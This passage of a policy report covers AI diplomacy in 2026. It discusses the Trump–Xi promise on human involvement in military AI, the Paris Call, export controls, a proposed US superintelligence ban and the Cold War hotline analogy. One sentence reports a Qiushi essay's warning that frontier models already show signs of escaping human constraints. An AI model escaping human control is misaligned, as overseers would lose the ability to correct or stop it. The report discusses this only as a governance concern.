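The clearest result is a promise between Trump and Xi about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent calls it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, but he describes it in two ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which would leave plenty of room for a drone that picks its own targets in a small battle. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued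 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military promise. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

Biden and Xi made a similar promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise may be broader, but neither government has offered a way to check it, and Harack and colleagues rated AI weapons among the hardest subjects to verify.

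Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI, though they had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the assembled leaders that the United States would not allow rules that stifled AI. Reports of his words differ. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", which would include strict laws at home. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation". Under either version, he would not welcome an international agency with power over American companies.

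The US and China have kept chips, the hardware on which every design in this report depends, out of their talks on AI safety. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative had kept export controls off the agenda in September, and Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over chips as unresolved.

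### Other steps, with and without the great powers

The United States has been more willing to cooperate on the supply of chips. Pax Silica, a declaration it launched in December 2025, brings together partners including Japan and South Korea to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Some of the partners are also countries Belfield wanted as founders of his Secure Chips Agreement. But the declaration does not make a buyer's access to chips depend on the buyer's safety rules.

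On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. A company could therefore decide that outside testing was inappropriate for its next model without breaking its promise. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

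On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not binding on governments.

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that goes further than anything the leaders of the great powers have signed. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is not policy, but the party controls the journal closely, so officials have evidently decided that the subject is fit for discussion. This weakens the common American argument that Beijing does not take the danger seriously.

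U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The Republicans lost the midterm elections, so the next Congress may be more receptive to the idea, but Trump could veto any bill that passed.

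| Step | Who joined | What binds them | Chips, training or inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing | None |
| Seoul company promises, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Nothing legally | Training, at risk levels each company sets |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | All UN members may take part in the dialogue | No duties for developers | None |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | The United States and partner countries | Nothing legally | Supply of chips |
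| Incident channel and dialogue, 2026 | The United States and China | A promise to talk and to set up the channel | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Nothing legally | Outside tests "where appropriate" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill in the US Congress | Would bind American developers if passed | Training |

### What each group wants

The Trump administration wants to stay ahead in AI and avoid accidents. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and said the promise on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Exchanging testing methods and incident reports would suit this position. Such an exchange resembles the first two phases of Belfield's International AI Agency, in which governments test models and compare results. The administration also favours controlling chips, but it wants to decide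 alone who gets them, and the Secure Chips Agreement would require it to share that decision.

China calls for keeping AI "under human control" and for equal treatment, and it wants access to chips. It also presents itself as a friend to countries the market has neglected, though the sums it offers are sometimes modest. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi offered $20 million for regional cooperation on digital technology, clean energy, small businesses and other work. The whole amount would buy fewer than 600 H100 chips at their release price. An agency that shared benefits and wrote common standards would fit China's public position well. China would find inspections much harder to accept, although supporters of an agreement could quote the *Qiushi* essay.

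Middle powers are less united. The countries that signed the Paris Call want outside testing and early warnings, which they could develop into common standards like those of the certification regime. European governments also want models that the US government cannot switch off, and are paying for a joint laboratory. These aims are compatible, but a country that depends on American chips will hesitate to bar imports from the United States if the US regulator fails an audit.

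States without compute mostly ask for access to it and a say in how it is governed. The regional GPU pools proposed in Barbados would come closest to giving them both. A cap on training would affect these countries little at first, since hardly any of them train large models, but it could also leave them permanently dependent on buying AI from others. They have the most votes at the UN, but they are the least able to get what they vote for carried out.

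Together, these positions allow for shared tests, incident reports and some help with compute. Plan A or a cap would work only if both the United States and China accepted foreign inspectors, and nobody in power in either country has publicly offered to do so.

### Does a hotline lead to limits?

These agreements may lead to stronger ones, since rivals usually begin with arrangements that demand little of them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial test ban that August. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, says he sees an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".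 The Washington summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, and the AI channel may benefit from the same contacts.

The Cold War comparison is less encouraging than it first appears. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the hotline probably did little to bring about the treaty. A hotline makes an arms race safer but does not necessarily end it. The superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet warhead stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and its peak in the 1980s.

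At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today would take only one or two in nine years, so diplomats would have to get from a hotline to limits much faster than they did with missiles.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University takes the pessimistic view in ABC News' September analysis. She says the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both also see AI as valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Events up to December 2026 fit her view better than the optimistic one. Trump has rejected a slowdown, Xi has asked for coordination without proposing a limit, and both governments continue to build their chip industries.

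A channel can also fail when it is needed. The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. China may be more willing to answer a call about a runaway AI system, because it would probably want the information. Even so, officials need to decide in advance who answers and what they must disclose.

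If the talks are a first stage, the governments could next publish a definition of a serious incident, name the offices that run the channel and practise using it. They could then agree to notify each other of very large training runs, which would reveal little about methods and would bring compute into the discussion for the first time.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they still have to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Since the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could easily interrupt it.
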